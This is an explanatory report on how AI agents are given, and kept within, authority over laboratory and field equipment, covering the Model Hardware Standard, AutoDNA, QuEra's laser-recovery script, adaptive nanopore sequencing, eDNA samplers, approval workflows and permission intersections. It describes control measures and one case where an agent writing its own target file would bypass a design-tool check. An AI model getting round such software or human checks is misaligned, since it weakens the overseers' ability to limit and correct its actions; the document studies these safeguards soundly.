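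According to *Holding the Light* (2026), by QuEra, a quantum computer company that tested MHS, the standard enforces a device's declared limits at the connection to the hardware, independently of the model. It does the same for emergency stops and for interlocks, which block a device from acting in an unsafe state. This protects equipment from a bad request but not from a badly chosen limit. If the water authority's technician entered a maximum of 10,000 millilitres for a filter that can take 1,000, the driver would enforce the wrong number.

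The technician could also record that the authority wants to keep six filters for emergencies, but the sampler would still accept a command to use the last filter unless the driver enforced the reserve.

An agent can send commands through MHS in three ways:

- **The Model Context Protocol (MCP).** This is an open standard, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, for connecting AI models to other software. It suits individual tool calls.
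- **The command line.** The agent enters text commands, as a programmer does in a terminal window.
- **Code files.** The agent writes a program that chains together commands for one or more devices. Anthropic recommends this for long jobs and for operations that have to run faster than the model can reason.

Some automated laboratories already used MCP. The review *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering* describes one such system, in which agents read instrument status and run the equipment. In three rounds, the system found an enzyme that reduced DNA sequencing errors by 37 percent compared with a commercial one.

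MHS works with models from any developer, but only with equipment that has a programmable interface. *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic is helping manufacturers add MHS connections to existing products. None of the early projects in Anthropic's announcement ran a DNA sequencer, though the diagnostics company QIAGEN was trying out MHS on a machine that purifies DNA. Anthropic had not published the MHS specification at launch, so outsiders could not check how the driver enforces its limits.

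### What the laboratory trials found

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon tested whether the software would prevent a job from starting when it should not. They connected a liquid handler, a robotic arm, cameras and a plate reader, which measures light from samples in a tray of small wells. The equipment ran from three computers with incompatible interfaces, and the plate reader had only on-screen controls. Writing the drivers and coordination software took about eight hours, compared with several weeks for a typical vendor's setup.

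The researchers then created six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked the job each time, before any device moved. This is encouraging, but the test covered only six faults, all present before the job started. It did not include problems that develop once liquid is moving, such as a tip that clogs halfway through a transfer.

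The agent in this trial, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8 according to Digital Trends, also made decisions between runs. It was measuring how an effect changed with the concentration of a substance. The first run used too high a top concentration and gave a poor result. The agent sensibly discarded the plate, halved the concentration and repeated the experiment, using up a second plate. It accepted the second result without human intervention.

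Zihao Song, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, gave an agent the power to end a qPCR run in progress. The method copies a chosen stretch of DNA through repeated heating and cooling while measuring how much there is. The agent monitors the resulting curves and halts the run at the right moment. Ecologists use qPCR to look for particular species in water. DNA from a rare animal may show up only in the late cycles, so an agent that stopped too early could miss a small crayfish population in a river and report that there was none.

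In Genentech's trial, Claude made a problem worse when the returning data did not show the cause. The biotechnology company had Claude tune how fast a liquid handler moved water and a protein solution. Claude recovered without help when the robot failed to pick up a pipette tip. But the protein solution tended to foam, and the bubbles interfered with the liquid-level sensors. Claude treated the resulting errors as a software fault and retried in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles.

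Genentech's researchers had to explain to Claude that the cause was physical. Once they told it to move to a clean well and mix less, it did so for the rest of the run, and the team saved the lesson for later use. A driver that checks each command separately can miss this kind of failure, because each retry can stay within the safety limits and still make matters worse.

### AutoDNA

AutoDNA, the DNA laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, turns requests in ordinary language into pipette movements. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes its six agents, which use language models. The Experiment Planner designs the procedure with help from a Literature Researcher, a Reagent Manager that tracks supplies, and a Hypothesis Proposer that suggests reasons for poor results. A Program Developer then writes code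 for the instruments. The Hardware Executor and Validator schedules and runs that code, checks the results and reports back to the Experiment Planner.

The Program Developer uses the instruments' technical documents to create "atomic services", which are single device functions that an agent can call. A thermal cycler, which heats and cools samples, has one service to set the temperature and another to start the reaction. A pipette has one to transfer liquid and another to mix it. Each service is written in Python and has a description in ordinary language.

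These descriptions serve much the same purpose as the reference file in MHS, except that an AI agent extracts the information from manuals instead of asking the equipment's users. If the agent misreads a manual, the error could affect every program that uses the service.

Wu and colleagues found that without the services, the agent wrote only an outline that no instrument could run. With them, it wrote working code for a test that detects a chosen genetic sequence, and it added a command to close the tubes before heating. The agent also found that its code had left out a transfer of liquid, so the machines would have heated and measured empty wells. A check of individual commands might have missed this error, because each command could be valid on its own.

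*Nature* published the study on 4 November 2026. According to *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Sina (新浪网), the system first runs its code in a simulation that tracks liquid volumes, the position of labware and instrument settings. In one experiment, the simulation showed that the code would try to measure a sample before it was in the instrument. James Zou, a Stanford University data scientist quoted in the report, argues that agents and instruments need standard interfaces, or each autonomous laboratory could become a custom engineering project.

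AutoDNA can serve several users at once. 江 (2026), in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, reports that AutoDNA's software tracks the state of the instruments and allocates them so that experiments meet their timing requirements. In a trial with three simultaneous requests, one experiment needed a heater that another was using, so the agents rewrote the code to use a thermal cycler instead. A user of such a system may therefore request an experiment without choosing which instruments run it.

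In the longest demonstration, AutoDNA encoded digital data, made 78 DNA strands to store it, prepared and sequenced them, and recovered the original content exactly. It coordinated more than 20 instruments through 11,382 hardware steps over about 203.5 hours. People occasionally cleared waste, and refilled reagents and other supplies when the system reminded them.

That is roughly one step a minute for eight and a half days, but the number of steps does not show how many decisions the agents made. In the preprint, Wu and colleagues count each use of an atomic service as a step, and DNA synthesis repeats a short cycle many times. The agents had also worked out the synthesis procedure in earlier experiments, so they retrieved the stored version instead of designing it again.

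### Scripts that run without the agent

An agent can also write a complete script and then play no part when the script runs. In a small example from Anthropic, Claude adjusted a laser, checked the effect through a camera and repeated this until it had a reliable method. It then wrote a script that aligns the laser with a single command.

QuEra tested the same approach on a harder problem. The company's quantum computers use lasers that must hold an exact frequency. When a laser drifts too far, the machine stops until someone resets it, which takes an expert 5 to 10 minutes. Four specialists had spent two to three weeks writing a recovery script, but it covered only the failures they had thought to list and worked 58 percent of the time.

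QuEra then gave the problem to Claude through MHS, on equipment set aside for testing. Four instances of Claude shared the work. One proposed an improvement, another wrote it into the script, a third ran the script on the laser, and a fourth read the log and decided what to change next. They repeated this hundreds of times overnight and produced a decision tree, a program that chooses its next step based on the instrument readings.

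QuEra tested the finished script in 100 trials for each of seven kinds of disturbance, without giving it any information about which one had occurred. The script recovered the laser in 695 of the 700 trials (99.3 percent) and correctly reported failure in the other five. The laser also slipped 43 times on its own during the pilot, and the system recovered it every time. No AI model took part in the 700 trials. QuEra (2026) describes the product as an ordinary program that people can inspect, "not a model making decisions at runtime".

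Here, whoever writes the script decides in advance how the equipment will respond. When the laser slips at three in the morning, the script follows steps that Claude set out weeks earlier. QuEra still controls the laser, because it can change or stop the script and Claude cannot.

This is also true of human programmers. The engineers who wrote a sequencer's firmware do not control every machine that uses it, even though each one follows their instructions. An AI that writes a script, however, may have tried more cases than any person has reviewed. QuEra's engineers set the limits of the project, reviewed each step, decided what counted as proof, and then had 700 trials to judge by. Using the script was therefore a real human decision, and the script's later adjustments to the laser are not external actions by Claude under the definition used here.

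The answer changes if the agent starts the script itself. Suppose the crayfish agent writes a schedule that takes a sample every six hours whenever the river rises by 30 centimetres, and loads it onto the water authority's sampler without anyone reviewing it. Each pump start is then an external action by the agent, even if the agent has been idle for a week. As with a sequencing run in progress, removing the agent would not stop the pump. Someone would have to find the schedule on the sampler and delete it.

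The owner of the equipment can read, test and refuse a fixed script before it runs, which is not possible with decisions an agent has yet to make. But a script cannot deal with a situation its author left out. If Genentech had used a script that retried after every liquid-level error, the script would have kept making foam until it reached a limit or someone stopped it. Claude did not prevent the foaming either, but a researcher could explain the problem to it and get a different response during the same run.

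A script may lack the caution an agent showed while writing it. During QuEra's pilot, Claude often stopped to ask a person for confirmation before actions it judged slightly risky, and some experiments stayed paused overnight. When the finished script runs, there is no operator to ask. If a step still needs a person's approval, someone has to build that requirement into the script or the equipment.

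Many systems combine the two arrangements. AutoDNA's agents write code, let the instruments run it, and revise the procedure when the results come back. At QuEra, the recovery script ran without Claude, but at the time of the announcement Claude was still involved whenever the company tuned the laser. The same laser could therefore be under an AI agent's direct control at some times and run from a fixed script at others.

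## What the equipment decides for itself

QuEra's recovery script chose each step from the laser's readings. Many machines have similar rules built in, so one command from an AI agent can start a series of choices that the agent doesn't make. Here, a device "decides" something when its software selects between actions using a measurement taken after the command arrived. A river sampler makes one such decision when it stops pumping because the filter has clogged, while a nanopore sequencer can make hundreds in a second.

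### Adaptive sampling

In adaptive sampling, a nanopore sequencer chooses, while it is reading a DNA strand, whether to go on reading it or eject it. Before the run, the operator loads two files into the control software. One is a reference, which should contain the genome of everything in the sample. The other is a target list, which gives the start and end of each stretch of DNA that matters to the study. Oxford Nanopore's *Adaptive Sampling technical guide* (2026) sets out what happens next at each pore:

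1. A strand enters, and the device records about one second of signal, which covers roughly the first 450 bases.
2. A fast basecaller turns the signal into letters.
3. The software finds where those letters belong in the reference.
4. It checks whether that position is inside a target.
5. If it is, the device reads the rest of the strand. If not, the device reverses the voltage across the pore, which pushes the strand out and makes room for another.

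Lapka, Poniatowska-Rynkiewicz and Zmienko (2026), in *Adaptive sampling*, explain that the machine can reverse the voltage at one pore without affecting the rest. Reading a strand of 30,000 bases takes about 67 seconds, long enough for the pore to check and reject dozens of other strands. On a flow cell with a thousand working pores, no person or language model could review each choice as it happens.

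The device can use the list to choose which strands to keep, in enrichment mode, or which to eject, in depletion mode. The choice affects what a study can find. In an experiment Lapka and colleagues describe on human vaginal samples, about 88 percent of the reads were human without adaptive sampling. Rejecting listed human DNA cut this to 35 percent, and keeping only listed bacterial DNA cut it to 8 percent. But keeping only the listed bacteria also changed their apparent proportions significantly, while rejecting human DNA largely preserved them. *Enrichment techniques for clinical metagenomics* also suggests that rejecting the host's DNA may preserve the breadth of an ordinary survey, since nobody has to guess what else is in the sample.

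Suppose the crayfish agent supplied a list that kept only crayfish DNA. If the sample also contained DNA from an invasive mussel that nobody expected, the sequencer would eject the mussel's long strands. It would save only about the first 450 bases of each, leaving much less sequence to identify the mussel from. DNA in river water is often too short for this to matter, because strands under about 450 bases leave the pore before the device can reject them.

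The device keeps or ejects a strand based on where the strand begins. It will eject one that starts 10,000 bases before a target, even if the strand runs through the target, unless the operator has added a margin to the target. Oxford Nanopore's design tool adds a margin of 20,000 bases by default. The device can also enrich close relatives of a target. Lapka and colleagues report that when researchers targeted one of five *E. coli* strains in a mixture, the sequencer enriched all five.

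Mistakes in the files can go unnoticed. Oxford Nanopore warns that if the target list is invalid, the device treats the whole reference as the target and the run "appears to be working normally". A list written for one version of the human genome can also target the wrong DNA when used with another version, without any visible error. The operator can check for such problems by calculating what share of strands the device should accept and comparing it with the run's data. Some variation is normal, so a small error could still be missed.

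### BOSS-RUNS: a target list that changes during the run

An ordinary target list stays the same throughout a run, but BOSS-RUNS, a program for nanopore sequencers, updates its list as data arrive. Lapka and colleagues describe it as working at "a higher decision-making layer". BOSS-RUNS changes the rules, and another program, Readfish, applies them and has strands identified and ejected.

For every position in a bacterial reference genome, BOSS-RUNS keeps a probability for each possible base and updates it with each new read. It then calculates how much one more read would be likely to change those probabilities:

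score = Σ P(b) × D(b)

The sum covers each base b that the next read could show. P(b) is the probability of seeing that base. D(b) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far apart the probabilities before and after the new read are. A position scores close to zero if many reads already agree on it. It scores high if few reads have covered it or the reads conflict.

For each starting point, BOSS-RUNS adds up the scores along the stretch that a strand starting there would probably cover. It ranks the starting points by the expected gain from reading on, then accepts them one by one as long as each addition raises the expected gain per unit of time.

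The program accounts for the time it takes to reject a strand. By default, it assumes that ejecting one strand and catching another takes as long as reading 600 bases. It also needs about 0.8 seconds of data to decide. A rejected strand therefore uses about 2.1 seconds of pore time, compared with about 7.6 seconds for a complete strand of average length in the developers' test.

That test used eight species of bacteria in very unequal amounts, with the most common making up about 90 percent of the DNA. The developers ran BOSS-RUNS on half of a flow cell and let the other half read everything as a control. Within ten minutes, the program was rejecting almost all strands from the most common species. After ten hours, the BOSS-RUNS half had read each position in the scarce species' DNA, on average, 4.1 to 5.8 times as often as the control half. For a species that made up 1 percent of the DNA,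 under 5 percent of positions had fewer than five reads, against about 44 percent in the control. Because the program collected less data on the most common species, it missed slightly more of that species' genetic variants.

With a fixed list, whoever writes the list sets the policy, and the device makes each decision under it. An AI agent that wrote the list would determine what kind of DNA the machine kept, but would not decide on individual strands. With BOSS-RUNS, the operator picks the reference genomes and accepts the programmers' view that the best strand to read is the one that most reduces uncertainty. This does not suit every study, because the program is designed to even out coverage. A researcher who wants to know how common each species is has to count reads instead.

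An agent could also take over more of the process through Read Until, an Oxford Nanopore programming interface that lets outside software control in real time which strands the sequencer ejects. A language model would be too slow to respond to each strand, but it could write a program that did.

### Samplers that follow a timetable and samplers that react

Water samplers make far fewer decisions. They differ mainly in what starts a sample. Some pump at set times, and others pump when a sensor reading meets a condition.

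The Environmental Sample Processor (ESP), a robotic sampler from MBARI, can collect samples in response to conditions in the water when it travels on an autonomous underwater vehicle. Its third generation carries 60 cartridges, each with the filters and chemicals for one sample, and typically stays at sea for up to 21 days. *In situ Autonomous Acquisition and Preservation of Marine Environmental DNA* (2019) reports a trial near Monterey Bay. Researchers programmed the vehicle to find a patch of water rich in chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, and then trigger the ESP. The vehicle circled in the layer with the most chlorophyll and searched for that layer again after every three samples. It collected 11 samples in 12 hours underwater while drifting 4.5 kilometres.

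The ESP also determined how much water to filter. The researchers had set a target of one litre, but the machine stops early if the flow drops too low or 75 minutes pass. All 11 samples fell short, at 629 to 954 millilitres. None took longer than 58 minutes, so the machine presumably stopped because clogging had reduced the flow.

A sensor rule depends on the measurement used to set it. *Diel and eddy driven changes in microbial gene expression and biogeochemistry* describes an expedition in which a vehicle carrying an ESP followed water at the temperature that marked the depth of the chlorophyll peak. That temperature differed between the two legs of the cruise. If the vehicle had used the first leg's temperature on the second, it could have sampled the wrong layer even while following its instructions.

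Some hardware can either choose when to sample or follow a preset plan. Yamahara and colleagues describe the Gulper, which is carried on an underwater vehicle and takes up to ten samples, either in response to the vehicle's sensors or at preset places and depths.

The riverbank autosampler in *Field trials of an autonomous eDNA sampler in lotic waters* follows a timetable. On the Hudson River, it completed all 56 scheduled samples, one every three hours for a week that included three days of rain. It had no rule for responding to the rain, but it stopped pumping if the flow fell too low. Only 48 percent of the samples reached or came close to the full two litres, and none of the 23 from the muddiest water did. An ecologist looking for crayfish DNA after a storm might therefore get the smallest samples when they are most important.

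The autosampler detected species about as often as manual methods did across the four rivers in the trials. In two of the rivers, it also recovered much more DNA. On the Hudson, the average concentration was 5.5 times that from a backpack sampler, and the researchers could not establish why. Results from other machines vary. *Automated eDNA and eRNA profiling for biodiversity monitoring* (Beiko, Tolman and colleagues, 2026) compared water samples from a DOT sampler with samples collected by hand. The DOT samples showed more diversity in a harbour, less in a lake, and no clear difference in a pond.

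DNA from one sample can also contaminate the next, because they pass through the same hose. During the river trials, researchers ran clean water through the autosampler five times as a check and found DNA from the target species in four of those checks, despite a five-litre flush each time. The concentrations were often at least ten times lower than in the river samples taken before and after. Even so, if the nine o'clock sample had been full of crayfish DNA, a faint trace at noon would be weak evidence that any was still in the river. The DOT sampler washes its tubing with acid between samples to reduce this problem.

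If a sampler runs on a timetable, its owner can work out in advance when the filters will run out. A sampler that reacts to sensors can catch a brief event, but nobody can know in advance when its filters will run out, and a faulty sensor could make it use them all in a day.

### What limits the device's decisions

Manufacturers and owners set some limits in the control program or firmware, such as a maximum pressure or a minimum flow. Other limits are harder for a user to see. For example, adaptive sampling has its own basecaller, which MinKNOW users cannot change or turn off.

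A limit may also apply only to a design tool. Oxford Nanopore's tool will not export a target list that covers less than 0.1 percent or more than 10 percent of the genome, but the sequencer will run such a list. An AI agent that writes its own target file would therefore bypass the check. An agent can have good reason to do this. For example, the tool would block a list of three well-known cancer genes, which covers 0.012 percent of the human genome.

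An interlock, such as one that stops a centrifuge from spinning with its lid open, overrides any command. Unlike a maximum speed, it depends on the machine's condition, because a speed that is safe with the lid closed can be dangerous with it open. Some interlocks are software, but a mechanical latch or a switch that cuts the power can still work if the software is faulty or an intruder has altered it.

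Interlocks work only for conditions the machine can detect. *Automated eDNA sampling for marine monitoring and biosecurity* (Scriver, von Ammon and colleagues, 2026) reports that an autosampler in a New Zealand marina sometimes recorded a filtered volume of zero. The likely causes were wrongly inserted filters and clogged hoses. A switch that detected a badly seated filter could have stopped the pump and alerted someone, but it would not have detected a clog.

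Power and maintenance also limit what a sampler can do. The marina project was meant to collect a sample every day for over a month, but a battery failure and handling errors left one week with no samples and the next with only three. Melissa Tipene, a volunteer from the local Māori community of Ngāti Manu, replaced the filters every eight days, checked the battery and cleaned the intake. An AI agent with full access to the schedule would still have depended on her work.

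Supplies also run out. The DOT sampler carries nine filters and separate bags of acid, preservative and clean water. *Compact and automated eDNA sampler for in situ monitoring of marine environments* notes that most of the simpler, cheaper samplers have a single filter and usually no chemicals for cleaning or preservation. Somebody has to visit a single-filter sampler before it can take a second sample.

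Computing power can limit adaptive sampling. If too many flow cells share a sequencer's processors, each decision takes longer, and unwanted strands may pass through a pore before the device can eject them. Another customer's run on the same machine could therefore weaken an agent's control over its own run, even if nobody changed the agent's settings or permissions.

### Supervisory control

Supervisory control means setting goals and limits for a device that makes its own moment-to-moment decisions. For instance, a driver using cruise control chooses a speed, and the car controls the throttle. An AI agent can supervise laboratory or field equipment in the same way.

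| Equipment | What the supervisor sets | What the equipment decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sequencer with a fixed target list | The reference, the targets, and whether to keep or reject them | Whether to finish reading each strand |
| Sequencer with BOSS-RUNS | The reference genomes and any regions of interest | Which parts of the genomes still need reading, and whether to finish each strand |
| Riverbank autosampler | The times, the volume and the minimum flow | When to stop pumping |
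| ESP on an underwater vehicle | The feature to look for and the stopping rules | Where and when to sample, and when to stop |

An agent keeps most of its control over a device that can refuse commands. If an interlock blocks a pump from starting in one state, the agent can still start it in others. The manufacturer or owner also has some control, which they exercised when they installed the interlock.

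It is harder to say how much an agent controls when the device works out the details for itself. If an agent controlled only what it specified, an agent that programmed the Monterey vehicle would have had no control over where it sampled, and anyone could avoid having control by giving vaguer instructions. But it goes too far to say that the agent controls everything the device does in pursuit of the goal. If an agent supplies an invalid target list and the sequencer keeps everything, the result comes from the manufacturer's default and may be the reverse of what the agent's instructions called for.

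A more useful test is what the supervisor can detect and correct while the device is running. An agent with live data could detect that the sequencer was accepting far too many strands, stop the run and restart it with a valid list. The agent would lose some pore life but keep a good deal of control. The Monterey vehicle was underwater for 12 hours, and radio signals hardly travel through seawater. Without an acoustic link, nobody on shore could have redirected or stopped it during that time, even with full permission.

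The samples could still be external actions by the agent, because a chlorophyll reading is not a further human decision. If an agent had programmed the vehicle and launched the mission without human review, all 11 samples would have been its external actions, including those taken kilometres from the first. The agent would have had very little control over any one sample once the vehicle dived, though.

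The crayfish agent could face a milder version of this problem. Suppose it orders 1,000 millilitres after a storm and the sampler stops at 400 because silt has clogged the filter. The agent can order another sample, but that would use a second filter, which might also clog. The agent cannot make the sampler pump past its pressure limit. If that limit is too cautious for a muddy river, the water authority or the manufacturer would have to change it.

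## How the AI's authority over the equipment is limited

The sampler's pressure limit applies to everyone who uses the machine. Owners and deployers can also set limits for one AI agent, such as how many filters it may use or when it has to ask a person first. The table lists the usual parts of such a limit, with examples from the crayfish case.

| Part of the limit | Example | What it restricts |
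|---|---|---|
| Permission for named actions | The agent may start a sample and read the log, but may not change the pressure limit | Which commands the agent can give |
| Budget | Twelve filters before the technician's next visit | How much the agent can use up |
| List of approved methods | Two sequencing scripts that the laboratory has tested | Which settings the agent can choose |
| Human approval point | The ecologist confirms any second sample on the same day | When the agent has to wait for a person |
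| Exclusive claim, a temporary reservation of a device | The agent reserves the sequencer for one run | Who can command the machine during that time |
| Stop command | The laboratory can end a run at any moment | How long an action can continue |
| Log | The account, time, command and result of every request, including refused ones | Nothing directly |

If the permissions are a list of what the agent may do, software can refuse everything else, including commands that nobody thought to forbid. The agent still needs a budget to keep it from using up the filters. A log prevents nothing, but people need one to check that the permissions and budget worked, and it may later help show who was at fault.

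These limits are reliable only if software enforces them, because a model can misread or overlook a limit that exists only in its written instructions. The Model Hardware Standard's reference file can hold some of the limits, and any interlocks on the machine still apply.

### One approval for a whole series of measurements

In a University of Toronto study, *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (November 2026), Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues tried most of these parts together. Their agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, used an instrument that separates a liquid mixture into its components and measures the mass of their molecules. People had filled 28 small wells on a plastic plate by hand, 24 with attempts to make a dye ingredient using different oxidising chemicals and four with controls. The agent chose which wells to measure and in what order, interpreted the results, and decided what to do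 next.

The agent could propose a measurement but could not command the instrument directly. The system worked as follows:

1. The researcher described the aim, and the agent drafted limits for the whole campaign. These covered the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the injection volume, the number of injections and the wells. (An injection is one measurement of one sample.)
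2. The researcher approved the limits once and separately switched on "agent execution".
3. The agent chose a well and submitted a request.
4. Software on the laboratory's server compared the request with the approved limits and checked that the sample existed and that no emergency stop was active.
5. Another program, on the instrument's own computer, checked that the instrument was free, that its queue had room, and that the method was on the laboratory's approved list.
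6. The instrument ran the sample, and the result started the agent's next turn.

The agent could not approve a campaign, exceed the budget, delete records or alter the history of its own tool calls. The method was fixed partly because measurements made with different methods are not comparable.

The agent made 465 tool calls during the campaign, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them.

| Reason for the refusal | Requests |
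|---|---|
| Agent execution was switched off | 1 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session held the instrument | 2 |
| The agent had repeated an identical request | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |

Each refusal came with an explanation, and the agent adjusted. For example, when agent execution was off, it posted its request in the shared project room for the researcher to review. All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes, and most were for routine problems such as clashes and duplicates. The study is therefore good evidence that such software can sort out these problems. However, the agent never asked for an unapproved method or tried to exceed its budget, so the study did not test whether the software would enforce those two limits.

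In the longest period without a message from the researcher, 8 hours and 27 minutes, the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. By the end of the campaign, 26 of the 28 wells had usable data, and the agent had flagged the other two as probable sample-transfer failures. It found that potassium permanganate made far more of the product than any other oxidising chemical, and a separate analysis of the same data gave the same result. The researcher approved the range of choices, but nobody made a further decision about each well before the instrument ran it, so the campaign's injections were external actions by the agent.

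About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for a measurement of every well and raised the budget from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went straight into the campaign's record, outside the approval procedure. Liu and colleagues report this as a limitation of their system. The researcher had the authority to raise the limit, and the agent did not raise it on its own, but anyone who checked only the original approval would have found the wrong limit. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, so the first limit would have been enough.

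The instrument also ran 12 injections that did not count towards the campaign's limit, including 11 that the agent had submitted before the campaign was approved, which brought the total to 32. A laboratory that wanted to limit wear on the instrument would need a budget that counted every injection across all campaigns.

Because the researcher had asked for every well, the physical campaign could not show how good the agent was at choosing among them. Liu and colleagues tested this in 23 simulated campaigns, in which a program returned the saved result for each well the agent picked. When allowed eight or more injections, the agent identified the best well every time. It typically reached that well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. But when allowed 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in sequence and reached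 the best one only at its 21st injection.

The 28-injection campaign was run only once, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that a budget can affect how an agent works as well as how much it uses. The crayfish agent might likewise choose its sampling times more carefully with 12 filters than with 24.

Liu and colleagues conclude that autonomy in such laboratories should come from "defining where an agent may act" rather than from unrestricted control of the hardware. They note that their software could check whether a request fell within the approved limits, but not whether an experiment was chemically hazardous. They also did not test the emergency stop during the campaign.

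### Limits that an agent writes and a person approves

The Toronto agent drafted its own limits for a person to approve. *PACE-SIMS* (Ievlev, Hare and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in which the agent also writes the instrument's safety limits. The instrument fires ions at a surface and identifies the particles they knock off. Each measurement destroys the spot it examines, so a mistake wastes material that nobody can replace.

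A researcher reviews the plan twice before a run, first to consider whether the planned measurements would answer the scientific question, and then to consider whether the plan is safe to run, starting with the safety limits. The researcher then starts the run by hand. From that point, a control program separate from the AI model enforces the limits.

Letting an agent write its own limits saves time, but it depends on a person noticing the errors. In this case, the reviewer found that the agent had proposed a height range for the sample stage that would have blocked every planned measurement position. The person and the agent corrected this and several other problems over 12 turns of discussion.

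The paper and its supplement differ on what the person reviewed. In the main text, the second review covers the finished program. In the supplement, the person approves a plan at that review, and the agent writes the program afterwards. The difference matters because a program can contain an error that was not in the plan.

The run itself used four films of tungsten oxide. The agent paused after each measurement and could make only one of four decisions:

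- **Accept** the measurement and go on to the next.
- **Correct** a setting by a fixed formula, repeat the measurement on a spare spot, and keep the new setting.
- **Retry** once on a spare spot with the same settings.
- **Hold** the run and call a person.

The formula for a correction was:

new setting = current setting × measured value ÷ target value

For example, the plan called for 50 to 60 data points through the depth of each film. The sputter setting controls how much material the beam removes between readings. At a setting of 11, the third film gave 66 points. If the target is 55, the middle of the range, the formula gives 11 × 66 ÷ 55 = 13.2, and the agent changed the setting to 13. It had to correct the setting for three of the four films. The corrections agreed closely with independent measurements that the researchers had withheld from the agent.

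The agent also used its power to pause the run. The ion beam faltered during one measurement, so the agent repeated the measurement on a spare spot. The signal was about 30 percent too low, so the agent paused and asked for help before using up more of the film. An operator realigned the beam, and the run resumed 13 minutes after the failed repeat finished.

The agent took 35 measurements in 8.1 hours, and 21 met every criterion without needing judgement. Ievlev and colleagues acknowledge that conventional software could have made most of the decisions. They see the agent as mainly useful for problems that nobody wrote a rule for, such as working out that the fault lay in the beam and not the sample.

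The researcher could change far more than the agent could, including the sequence of measurements, but had to stay within the same safety limits. All changes went through one shared record, and the control program determined when it could apply them safely. The agent could stop a run only if the operator had given it permission for that run.

In BaseCamp, the system that makes decisions about sequencing data, human approval comes later. Bandara and colleagues require a person to approve a filtered set of genetic variants before any later analysis uses it, and each report before its release. If the system's models disagree and the evidence doesn't settle it, a person decides. The approver therefore sees an actual result, whereas the researchers in Toronto and Oak Ridge approved a range of actions in advance. BaseCamp can wait for an answer because its data are already on a disk, while a river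 sampler often can't because the water is moving past.

### Exclusive claims and who prevails

Two parties can interfere with each other even if both stay within their permissions. A technician might start a cleaning cycle on the sequencer just as the agent starts a run. An exclusive claim prevents this by letting only one party command the machine at a time.

Industrial robots have a safety rule of this kind, called single point of control. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a guide from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, defines it as the ability to operate a robot so that only one source of control can start its motion and no other source can override it. A worker beside a robotic arm needs to be sure that nobody in another room can start it.

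The rule is also in ISO 10218, the current international standard for industrial robots. Part 1, for manufacturers, lists single point of control among the robot's safety functions (ISO, 2025). Part 2, for companies that install and use robots, has a new section on local control, remote control and single point of control, according to IDEC's *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026).

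RobotStudio's *Control Station Write Access*, a guide for programmers of ABB's robots, describes one way to decide who controls a machine when two parties want it. A program has to log in, register and request "write access" before it can start the robot, change the robot's program or alter its safety settings. External control must also be on at the robot's handheld unit before any outside program can do this. Only one station can hold write access at a time, but the handheld unit can take it from an outside program at any point. An outside program can only send another outside program a request to release write access, which the other program can ignore.

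An AI agent that connected over a network would count as an outside program. It would have to yield to a person with the handheld unit but could refuse to yield to another agent. On ABB's system, an outside program also keeps its write access after a restart or a lost connection, unless it chose otherwise when it registered. An agent that crashed could therefore block other outside programs from using the robot until someone took control locally.

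Laboratory instruments can be reserved in a similar way. SiLA 2, the laboratory standard, includes a locking feature called LockController. SiLA's *LockController example* (2021) tests the feature with client metadata, extra information that a program sends with its commands.

The industrial standard OPC UA, published by the OPC Foundation, has more detailed rules for locks. A locked device rejects a second request for the lock and any changes from other programs. The lock expires if its holder is inactive for too long, so a crashed agent would not keep the device locked indefinitely. But expiry does not cancel a command that is already running, so the next user could take over a machine that is still carrying it out. Other programs can read from a locked device by default, though the standard lets the device's software block reading too.

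Control can also depend on a user's rank. In the control software for ALICE, a particle physics experiment at CERN, a user cannot normally release a lock that someone else holds. According to the documentation from AliceO2Group, users with a high enough role can force the release, but the software first asks for confirmation if the detector is in use.

The water authority would need a rule that favours the owner. If a tanker overturned upstream while the agent held a claim on the sampler, the authority's staff could not wait for the claim to expire. A commercial laboratory might accept more limits, since breaking a customer's claim during a run could waste an irreplaceable sample. It could promise in a contract to break a claim only for safety or to repair a fault.

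In either case, a claim should not prevent other people from stopping the machine. ABB does not list stopping the robot among the actions that need write access, and its guide tells users to make sure the emergency stop is within the operator's reach before they enable motion.

### Combining the limits of several parties

Delegated authority is permission to act that one party passes to another, and it cannot exceed the first party's own authority. For example, if the water authority never gave the university the right to change the sampler's pressure limit, the university cannot give that right to its agent.

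When several parties set limits, the agent may do only what all of them allow. In mathematical terms, its authority is the intersection of their permissions:

agent's authority = what the owner allows ∩ what the university allows ∩ what the agent's software allows

When the limits are maximum numbers, the intersection is the smallest one. Suppose the water authority allows the university to use 16 of the 24 filters, the university allows its agent 12, and the agent's software permits up to 20. The agent may then use 12:

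min(16, 12, 20) = 12

The software's limit of 20 has no effect. If the university raised its own limit to 18, the agent could use only 16, because the university received 16 and cannot pass on more than that.

Time limits work the same way. Suppose the authority allows sampling only between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., and the university allows it only in the first 12 hours after heavy rain. If the rain ends at midnight, the agent may sample from 6 a.m. until noon. If the university had allowed only the first four hours, the two periods would not overlap and the agent could not sample, even though both parties had given it permission.

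A budget that several users share is harder to calculate. The authority's 16 filters might be for everyone on the university's account, including the ecologist. If the ecologist has already taken six samples by hand, only ten of the 16 remain:

min(16 − 6, 12, 20) = 10

The agent may therefore use only ten filters, although its own limit from the university is still 12. The agent's software could get this wrong if it counted only the agent's samples, so it would need the total from the sampler.

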